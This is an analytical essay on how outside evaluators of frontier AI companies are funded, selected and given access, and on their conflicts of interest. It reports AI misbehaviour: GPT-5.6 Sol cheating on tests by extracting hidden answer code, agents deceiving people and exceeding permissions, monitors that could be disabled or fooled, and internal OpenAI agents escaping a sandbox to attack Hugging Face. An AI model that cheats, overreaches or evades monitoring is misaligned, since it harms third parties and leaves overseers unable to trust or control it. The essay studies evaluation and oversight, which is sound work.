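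Evaluators of frontier AI also have very few potential clients. An evaluator with four clients of equal size would lose a quarter of its income if one left. In this respect, the market is closer to the mortgage market before 2008, which had a dozen or so dominant arrangers, than to Gujarat's, which had hundreds of plants.

Qualified evaluators are scarce too, although new ones are entering the market, including a practice that the consultancy Accenture is building with Anthropic. The shortage has one advantage, which is that it makes it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient evaluator. With two evaluators to choose from instead of five, the failing system's chance of obtaining a pass falls from 41 to 19 percent. But random assignment does little when only a handful of organisations can do the work and most already know the company. A regulator would also hesitate to bar a lenient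 evaluator if that removed a large share of the available expertise.

The most important difference may be that AI evaluations are harder to re-check. In Gujarat, a technician could take another sample from the same pipe or chimney a few days later. To repeat an AI evaluation, a second team needs the same version of the model, enough computing power, and often specialists and confidential information. Companies replace their models frequently, and Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding about one version should not carry over to the next without a fresh review. If the company kept the old version available, a second team could easily re-run a random sample of automated tests, but checking a judgement about whether the company's safeguards are adequate would require something much closer to a second evaluation.

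## How evaluators of AI companies are funded

Some evaluators of AI companies are funded by donations, some charge the companies they test, and governments run a few. Since September 2026, evaluators have also included a large consultancy that helps sell the products of the company it tests. An evaluator that refuses a company's money avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but the company can still influence it through free access, job offers or shared investors.

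### Donations and free access

The evaluator METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and relies mainly on donations. The Audacious Project provided its first large-scale funding, and its other supporters include the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street.

AI companies give METR free use of their models, which it needs for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. In an earlier fundraising post, METR listed this among its "conflicting incentives", since several companies provided free access even when it was not evaluating them. METR does not say how much this access is worth, so outsiders can't compare it with the donations it receives.

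METR has become stricter about gifts from AI company staff. It used to accept them as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. Almost half of METR's money could therefore have come from people whose wealth depended on the companies it assessed. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it now cannot accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. The wording does not cover former employees who still hold shares, though METR could still treat such a gift as a conflict of interest.

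*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes METR's policy on conflicts of interest among its own staff. Staff write down every potential conflict and how the person concerned contributed to the assessment, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read all of this would have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. The test is demanding, but METR's own staff have to guess what the outsider would think.

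### Fees, investors and earlier work

Evaluators that charge a fee can still publish unfavourable results. Epoch AI, for example, published Grok 4's low score on a test that xAI had paid for. Evaluators may also have financial ties other than fees, as the four organisations in OpenAI's pilot of embedded evaluation show.

METR takes no fees from AI companies, and Transluce takes none for its part in the pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. Goodfire, by contrast, is a company that makes tools for studying the inside of AI models, and it will use its own platform to analyse OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that the main audience for this work is its own researchers, and thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down.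 Goodfire evidently values its independence, but assessing a possible future buyer is still awkward.

Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, invested in Goodfire in April 2025 (Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*). If Anthropic has kept its shares, it owns part of a company that is assessing OpenAI.

The fourth organisation, Apollo Research, has worked with OpenAI before. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that the two jointly tested OpenAI's methods for preventing *scheming*, in which a model secretly works against its developer. Apollo will now have six people inside OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment. Financial auditors call this kind of prior involvement a self-review threat, because people may be slow to find fault with something they worked on, but the earlier work also means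 that Apollo knows where to look.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among the pilot's protocols. A cooling-off period restricts where people can work after an assessment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) recommends cooling-off periods to protect the company's secrets. They could also protect the evaluator's independence, but only if they delay moves to the assessed company as well as to its competitors.

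### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consultancy Accenture would evaluate its frontier models. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

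A Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026), described both companies as "committing" the money, which is stronger than Anthropic's own wording. The money is for building capacity, which could include recruitment, training and software, so the agreement is not a $1 billion fee. It is still a very large sum for this field. Spread evenly, the two investments would come to $400 million a year, roughly 40 times the total in the AI Safety Fund.

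Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, but neither existed yet. This is fair if Anthropic meant a source large enough to pay for permanent evaluation teams. But it already contributes to a smaller pool, the AI Safety Fund, and nothing prevents it from offering part of its $1 billion to a larger one. Anthropic deserves credit for being open about the problem, though this doesn't change Accenture's incentives.

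Accenture has a lot of other business with Anthropic. In December 2025, the two companies formed a joint group to train about 30,000 Accenture staff. Tens of thousands of Accenture developers were to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "our largest ever deployment", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI*. Anthropic announced that the companies also planned products for regulated industries such as finance and healthcare.

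Accenture is therefore a customer of Anthropic and also helps it reach other customers. As a customer, Accenture wants to know about any fault that could damage its own software. But it also earns money by helping clients adopt Claude, and it could lose some of that work if it reported that Claude was unsafe. Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will improve the evaluations. This is plausible. Accenture probably understands ordinary business use better than a small research group does, but it gained this knowledge through the same work that creates the conflict of interest.

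Accenture's size offers some protection against financial dependence on Anthropic. Even if Anthropic paid it $200 million a year, that would be about 0.3 percent of its annual revenue of about $70 billion. It also has a partnership with OpenAI, announced eight days before its 2025 deal with Anthropic, and TechInformed describes Accenture as a major channel for both Claude and ChatGPT. Accenture could afford to lose Anthropic as an evaluation client, although Faculty's evaluation team might not survive the loss. But because Accenture sells both companies' models, it has an interest in businesses continuing to buy AI.

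Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict of interest when it sold Enron consulting services as well as audits. After the Enron scandal, Congress barred auditors of US public companies from selling those companies many other services, but no such law applies to AI evaluators.

### Government money

Taxpayers fund public institutes such as UK AISI, so these institutes don't need fees from the companies they test. Some governments also pay outside evaluators. UK AISI helps fund METR, which also earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on the risk of losing control of AI systems.

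A company cannot punish a government-funded evaluator for a harsh finding by withholding a fee. But public institutes still rely on companies for early access to models. A government may also want an AI company to invest in its country, or may use the company's models in its own departments. An evaluator with money from several governments and many private donors is harder to pressure than one that depends on a single ministry.

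### The AI Evaluator Forum's rules

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations, has produced the closest thing to a common standard on these conflicts. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, which published AEF-1, its standard for third-party evaluations, on 4 December 2025. The standard includes a checklist for evaluators to complete.

AEF-1 requires that the company under test did not exercise "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. It also requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts clearly. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets out further conditions: evaluators should not accept payment or rewards that depend on their findings, and AI companies should not own or govern them or have "other significant commercial business" with them. The letter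 also calls for funding arrangements that give evaluators confidence they will still be funded after an unflattering report.

The letter appeared on the same day as the Accenture announcement. Accenture clearly doesn't meet the condition on other business. In October, Anthropic defined independence more narrowly, saying that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could plausibly meet that definition, since its other clients bring in nearly all of its revenue. The Forum's condition suits this case better, because a firm can have a lot to lose from a harsh report without depending on the client for its survival.

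Bak-Coleman's two essays are the most detailed criticism of the Forum so far. He argues that AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages but largely ignores the existing research on conflicts of interest, and that the checklist leaves out several common ones:

| Situation | Treatment in AEF-1, according to Bak-Coleman |
|---|---|
| The company under test controls the evaluator | Not allowed |
| A competitor owns shares in the evaluator | Disclosure required |
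| A competitor controls the evaluator | Not expressly barred |
| An evaluator also works for the company or a direct competitor | Covered by the checklist |
| An evaluator left the company recently, or is discussing a job there | No specific question |
| An evaluator's sister owns shares in the company | No specific question |
| An evaluator fears losing access to the next model | No specific question |

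Other fields often have stricter rules on conflicts of interest. The journal PNAS treats an interest as relevant if it arose in the 48 months before an author submitted a paper. The main US cardiology associations let a panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer join a discussion but not vote on related recommendations.

Two of Bak-Coleman's examples concern METR. The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to a May 2026 report that covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention his recent employment at OpenAI. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR accurately answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment, and it disclosed the talks in the report's disclosures section, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them.

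AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts could cover most of the cases its specific questions miss, and a conscientious evaluator would probably report them anyway. The gaps matter more when an evaluator wants to reveal as little as possible and can truthfully answer "No" to every specific question. Requiring evaluators to disclose jobs, consulting and job talks from the previous four years would close much of this gap with little added burden. Barring everyone with such a history would exclude many of the people who know how to assess frontier models, because they have worked for the companies that build them.

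### Access, jobs and donors

An evaluator that follows the Forum's payment rule exactly can still worry, as in the leniency model, that it will lose access to the next AI model if its report is harsh. This worry may be strongest for small organisations whose reputation depends on seeing things that other researchers cannot.

Individual staff can also have a financial reason to go easy on AI companies, since those companies might hire them. METR has said it has to compete directly with AI companies for researchers as pay at those companies has soared, and its recruiting depends partly on how much money it can raise. Suppose an AI company would pay a METR researcher $500,000 a year more than METR does. If a harsh report cut the chance of an offer by 10 percentage points, the researcher would lose an expected $150,000 over three years. METR would bear none of that loss, so an organisation needs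 rules about job talks even if its own funding creates no conflict of interest. The incentive could also favour harsh reports, if companies prefer to hire people who find serious problems.

The evaluators are also connected to one another, often through *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with the money available and has funded much of the work on AI safety. Bak-Coleman's essay gives the example of Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy and now heads Guidelight, one of the groups the essay discusses. Longview's pooled funds support METR. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce. Because of this personal link between METR and Transluce, both of which OpenAI has admitted as evaluators, agreement between them is somewhat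 weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups.

Bak-Coleman's most serious objection is that wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that pay for evaluators. Two such people are among METR's supporters. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, took part in it. Either may have since sold his shares. METR bars gifts from company employees but not from investors, and Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 allows donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

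A donor who owns shares in AI companies could push an evaluator towards either reassuring or alarming findings. A reassuring report might raise the value of the shares, but many of these donors give money because they think AI could be catastrophic, and they may be more receptive to alarming findings. They also influence which risks get studied. Bak-Coleman documents these connections but does not identify a finding that a donor changed, and he says his argument is about the funding structure and public trust, not individual behaviour. He compares the arrangement to oil companies funding environmental watchdogs, which is a fair test of how it looks to outsiders. But METR's donors also include large foundations with no obvious stake in AI, and METR does not need to get most of its money from any single donor. Publishing each large donor's share of the budget and any substantial AI holdings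 would help readers judge the risk of donor influence.

### The case for fees

Refusing fees does not make an evaluator independent, because so many indirect ties remain. It also means that donors pay to check the safety of someone else's commercial product, as METR's donors do when it assesses a company without charge. A company that creates a risk and profits from it should arguably pay to have it assessed, just as a factory pays to test its own waste. Fees also build the cost of safety work into the product's price, so that customers pay for it rather than charities.

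Donors can pay for short projects more easily than for permanent oversight. In March 2026, METR's first embedded assessment at Anthropic used one person for three weeks. Charnock and colleagues now recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Giving each of five companies a permanent team the size of Apollo's would take 30 people and cost $12 million a year, at $400,000 per person including overheads. If evaluators had to offer $1 million each to compete with AI companies, the total would be $30 million. A few large foundations could pay either amount, so evaluators would not need to charge fees just to reach this scale. The case for fees becomes stronger if each company also needs separate teams for biology, cyberattack and security.

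Tech Policy Press calls philanthropic support for independent assessments "unpredictable and insufficient" and published a proposal for companies to pay through a common fund instead. An evaluator that can't count on next year's donations will struggle to hire experienced people or keep them long enough to learn how a company works. But a fee provides stability only if the client can't easily stop paying it. Anthropic's standard supplier contract lets the company end the arrangement at any time, so an evaluator on those terms could lose its income faster than one with a two-year grant.

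Demand for paid evaluation work is likely to grow. Charnock and colleagues note that an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large AI developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with it. Charities are unlikely to want to pay for legally required audits of some of the world's richest companies. If evaluators such as METR continue to refuse fees, more of this work will go to consultancies and other commercial firms, some of which will have products to sell to the same clients.

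## What outside evaluators have found and what restricts them

The company being tested decides what an evaluator can see and usually has some say over what the evaluator can publish, regardless of who pays for the work. Evaluators have still found weaknesses in companies' safeguards and in companies' arguments that their models are safe. Much of the detailed public evidence comes from METR, which publishes the terms of its work alongside the results.

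The UK and US government institutes have had some of the most direct effects, since developers fixed some of the problems the institutes found before launch, as Brundage and colleagues note. Companies can most easily act on a specific fault with an obvious repair, but many of METR's findings are about harder questions, such as whether a company's evidence supports its conclusions.

### A test from outside: GPT-5.6 Sol

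In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR remote access to the final model, a version without the usual restrictions, and the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire about risks.

METR tried to measure the model's *time horizon*. This is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

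| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

For example, suppose a test has ten tasks that each take a person about 20 hours, and a model solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if it counts as success, and 50 percent if the evaluator drops those four tasks. The estimated time horizon would then be below, above or at 20 hours, respectively.

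Counting cheating as failure is a sensible default, but it can understate what a model can do, because a model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. The conclusion may well be right, but it relies less on METR's own test than a reader might expect.

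METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post. The two sides informally understood that the review was only to protect confidential information, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of it. However, OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A communications team is also an odd choice for finding technical secrets, so it would have been better to put the limits of the review in writing.

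### Four companies at once

METR obtained better terms for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models, with access to the chain of thought, and told it how they used these models internally. Each company received a private report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the public version.

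The report asked whether AI agents working inside a company could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the answer in three parts:

- **Ability:** Agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was cheap to check. They were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an opponent.
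- **Motive:** On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the job or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had done something egregious to gain long-term power.
- **Opportunity:** The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied and it was possible to disable or fool it.

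METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one going if the company seriously tried to shut it down.

This kind of conclusion would be hard to reach by testing a single model just before release. Apollo Research points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where agents work. METR also prefers to assess whole companies at regular intervals. But the companies supplied much of the information about their own practices, and an outsider can't easily notice what a company has left out.

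METR also predicted that more robust rogue deployments would become much more plausible within months. In July, OpenAI's internal models escaped from a sandbox during testing and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated over several days on an unauthorised message board.

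The team worked in OpenAI's offices for six days. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to give a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. But being on site made it easier to deal with gaps in the evidence. The investigators asked how OpenAI had compiled the datasets they were reading and requested a more complete set of transcripts.

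Six days is very short for an incident of this size. Investigators who arrive after the event also have to spend some of their time arranging contracts and permissions and learning how the systems work. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators already inside the company could start sooner, which is one of the better arguments for a permanent team.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic has given METR more and more access during 2026. One of the first things METR examined was the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report about the danger that AI might speed up or take over AI research. In a review dated 8 May, METR (2026) said it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

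Anthropic had relied heavily on a survey of its own staff about how they used the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* puts the number of staff surveyed at 16. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random and all 16 had agreed, as many as 17 percent of their colleagues could have disagreed. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and noted that its earlier research had found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic also showed METR some unpublished evidence, including an internal review of the report and some results from its monitoring for signs of faster research.

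In March, a METR researcher spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The researcher could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort, but METR thought this would be very hard for the models of the time. A model would have had to plan the attack in writing, and the monitors would have caught it almost immediately if they had been able to read the plan. OpenAI has since had METR stress-test its internal monitoring too and has provisionally agreed to another round.

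A larger assessment at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use.

Two weeks before the assessment ended, Anthropic announced employee-like access for six METR staff, who received company equipment and a place to work. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that they have nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic kept the right to redact certain sensitive information.

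#### The November findings

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

The estimate relied on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, the score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress in one. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible reasons for this gap. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than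 its competitors do.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help from AI. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further.

Readers cannot check most of these findings themselves. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because some confidential details might help other AI developers move faster.

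This reason is legitimate because details of how a company uses AI to speed up its research could be valuable to a rival that cares less about safety. But any rival would find them valuable, so the redactions also protect Anthropic's business. The finding appeared two weeks before the company's shares went on sale. It is hard to say whether Anthropic would have wanted the evidence to look stronger or weaker, since faster progress could attract investors but also alarm regulators.

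METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This gives readers a rough idea of how much they are taking on trust. But METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't check whether they would have interpreted it differently.

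#### Public and private versions of the same claim

The same engagement let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version was more equivocal, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

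METR used the private figures to calculate the speedup implied by one leading indicator, and got 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public statement's "less than two". The public wording was accurate if the estimate was right, but it suggested a comfortable margin when there was hardly any.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who had seen only the public report would have had little basis for disagreeing with Anthropic about the threshold.

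This is the best example so far of what access to confidential material can add. METR read two versions of a document and told the public that one was less reassuring than the other, which did not require discovering a hidden fault or repeating an experiment.

Anthropic is widening the programme. It said in October that it was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and had begun talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

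### OpenAI's embedded assessments

In September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. The four organisations that OpenAI admitted in November have much narrower assignments. Their own announcements and the descriptions from OpenAI that Mowshowitz quotes give these terms:

| Organisation | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Access to selected models, training data and monitoring records; two public reports |
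| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December; access to selected tests and a handful of models |

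Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

The rules on talking to staff are especially restrictive. Apollo's evaluators can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots," but that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to them at all. She also said that none of the four had access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

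OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and they can ask OpenAI for an official statement about something they have learned informally. The lack of standards is a difficulty, but it does not explain why OpenAI chose terms so much narrower than its chief executive's promise. An employee worried about a safety problem is unlikely to approach an evaluator who must first tell the company about the conversation.

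Apollo cannot publish anything based on a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule could prevent an evaluator from publishing gossip or a misunderstanding, and the evaluator can still use an employee's remark to decide what to investigate. But if the only evidence is what several employees say, OpenAI can keep the substance out of the report by refusing to confirm it.

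OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information. It may not ask Apollo for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions, a right it calls "meta-transparency". Transluce has similar protection. It can also take complaints to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

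OpenAI will give Transluce access to at least one model that it uses only internally, but Transluce cannot publish results about such models. This may be the most damaging restriction for the public, because the attack on Hugging Face involved internal models. The public report will therefore leave out the kind of system that has already caused serious harm. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings and has authority over the company, but it is part of OpenAI's own governance.

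Even a generous programme would need to define "employee-like" access, because most employees cannot see everything. Charnock and colleagues suggest a useful standard, the access given to staff who do similar risk assessments or to senior alignment researchers. They also propose that the company grant requests for further access unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it would share with the evaluator. Anthropic's terms for METR come fairly close to the proposed level of access, but OpenAI's terms for Transluce do not.

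OpenAI presents its programme as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. He also credits the company for letting in credible evaluators when nobody was forcing it to.

By early December, Apollo, one of the evaluators, was publicly accusing OpenAI of narrowing the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had planned to study training, testing and internal use, but its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training." Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result.

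Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Its complaint shows that the right to describe restrictions has some value. Without that right, Apollo might have had to either leave quietly or publish a weak report that looked like an endorsement.

### What outsiders add

Outside evaluators can bring expertise that a company lacks or has not applied. METR recognised the weaknesses in Anthropic's staff survey partly because it had studied similar surveys. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that an evaluator's expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. An evaluator that works with several companies can also see which problems those companies share. METR could do this for its Frontier Risk Report, whereas each company's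 staff would normally know only their own systems.

Outside evaluators also find weaknesses that in-house teams have missed, as METR did when it tested Anthropic's monitoring. Finding a weakness early can save a company a lot of money. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the Hugging Face attack caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and that the company's model development slowed temporarily. Three weeks of one researcher's time costs very little by comparison, though nobody knows whether an earlier assessment would have prevented the attack.

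The public also has more reason to believe an outsider. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, considered METR's November findings significant because most details about AI and its risks have come from the companies. Anthropic had already said that Claude increasingly helped to build its successors. METR gave people outside the company a numerical estimate to debate, with a range of uncertainty.

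It is much harder to measure how far the findings depend on outsiders having made them. The two reports on the Hugging Face attack allow a rough comparison. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found OpenAI's own report disappointing, with some good practical improvements but little reflection on the company's decisions or safety culture. He found METR's report far more revealing and alarming. But the two teams had different assignments and different access, and OpenAI had to cover its repairs as well as the agents' behaviour.

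No documented case compares a company's own staff with outsiders who had equal access to the same model. Anthropic might have found the weaknesses METR found just as quickly by assigning one more of its own people to look for them. The case for outsiders is strongest where a company had the relevant information but described it too favourably, as with Anthropic's "factor of 2", because another in-house team could not have corrected the public statement.

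It is also often unclear what a company changed after an evaluation. Charnock and colleagues propose that the company make a senior employee responsible for the response, publish which recommendations it will adopt, and report on its progress. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

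### What the access costs

The engagements so far have varied widely in size. METR's March test at Anthropic took three person-weeks, and its autumn assessment there took about 27. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI would take around 100 if all six evaluators worked full-time for four months. There are few qualified evaluators, so a project this large takes staff away from other research and from testing models before release. The company also has to vet the evaluators, prepare their equipment and answer their questions. Standard contracts and a single contact person would save some of this time.

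Evaluators also create security risks. METR holds confidential information from four competing AI companies, which makes it an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information in either case, but it treated both as near-misses and spent more on security.

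Working on site can reduce this risk, because the company does not have to send credentials or sensitive files over the internet. European Central Bank inspectors already work this way, in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting, with read-only access to its systems. At an AI company, however, visitors may overhear conversations or see systems unrelated to their assignment.

Inviting evaluators also creates a legal risk for an AI company, because their reports could become evidence in a later lawsuit. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach there. A competitor that refuses evaluators avoids this risk. Charnock and colleagues suggest several protections, including exit clauses that could let a company withdraw before the evaluator publishes. Such clauses would make companies more willing to take part, but companies would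 have most reason to use them when the findings were bad. The published reports would then make the industry look better than it was.

An evaluator's name on a report can falsely reassure the public by suggesting an audit, even when the evaluator has said otherwise, as METR did in its GPT-5.6 Sol post and in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to make this clearer. At the lowest level, which they considered the best of current practice in January 2026, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

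A clean report based on remote testing could also be less reassuring than one that listed several faults. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment were so obvious, and that OpenAI had detected them and told METR. It reasoned that more serious tendencies would probably have been visible too. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection, and would need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems to find out.

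Findings also go out of date quickly. METR published its judgement on Anthropic's models as of 15 July almost four months later, on 5 November. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and that the conclusions be treated as expired once those conditions change, which could happen within days or weeks.

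## Ways to stop companies choosing their own evaluators

In every outside evaluation, someone has to collect the money, pick the evaluator, set the scope and receive the report. AI companies now control most of these steps when their own models are evaluated. A company could keep paying while someone else controlled the rest, as already happens in several industries.

### Arrangements in other industries

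Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a review of a bank or other regulated firm by an outside expert, called a skilled person. Either the regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm pays. This needs no standing fund, so a government could copy it fairly quickly. It works best when the regulator already suspects a problem, because the regulator has to decide that a firm needs a review.

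In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of public companies, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the PCAOB. Companies and stockbrokers must pay fees to support the board. Kalkar and colleagues use the PCAOB as a model for collecting money for AI evaluations, but its fees pay for the overseer, and companies still choose and pay their auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, which could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also propose standard contract terms to prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

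Meta set up a trust to pay for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta initially gave the trust $130 million for six years and cannot take the money back. The trust also holds the members' contracts, which no one can end without the trustees' agreement. Meta therefore can't respond to an unwelcome ruling by dismissing a member or withholding that year's budget. But the Board still needs Meta to add money to the trust, so its independence is weakest when the money is running out.

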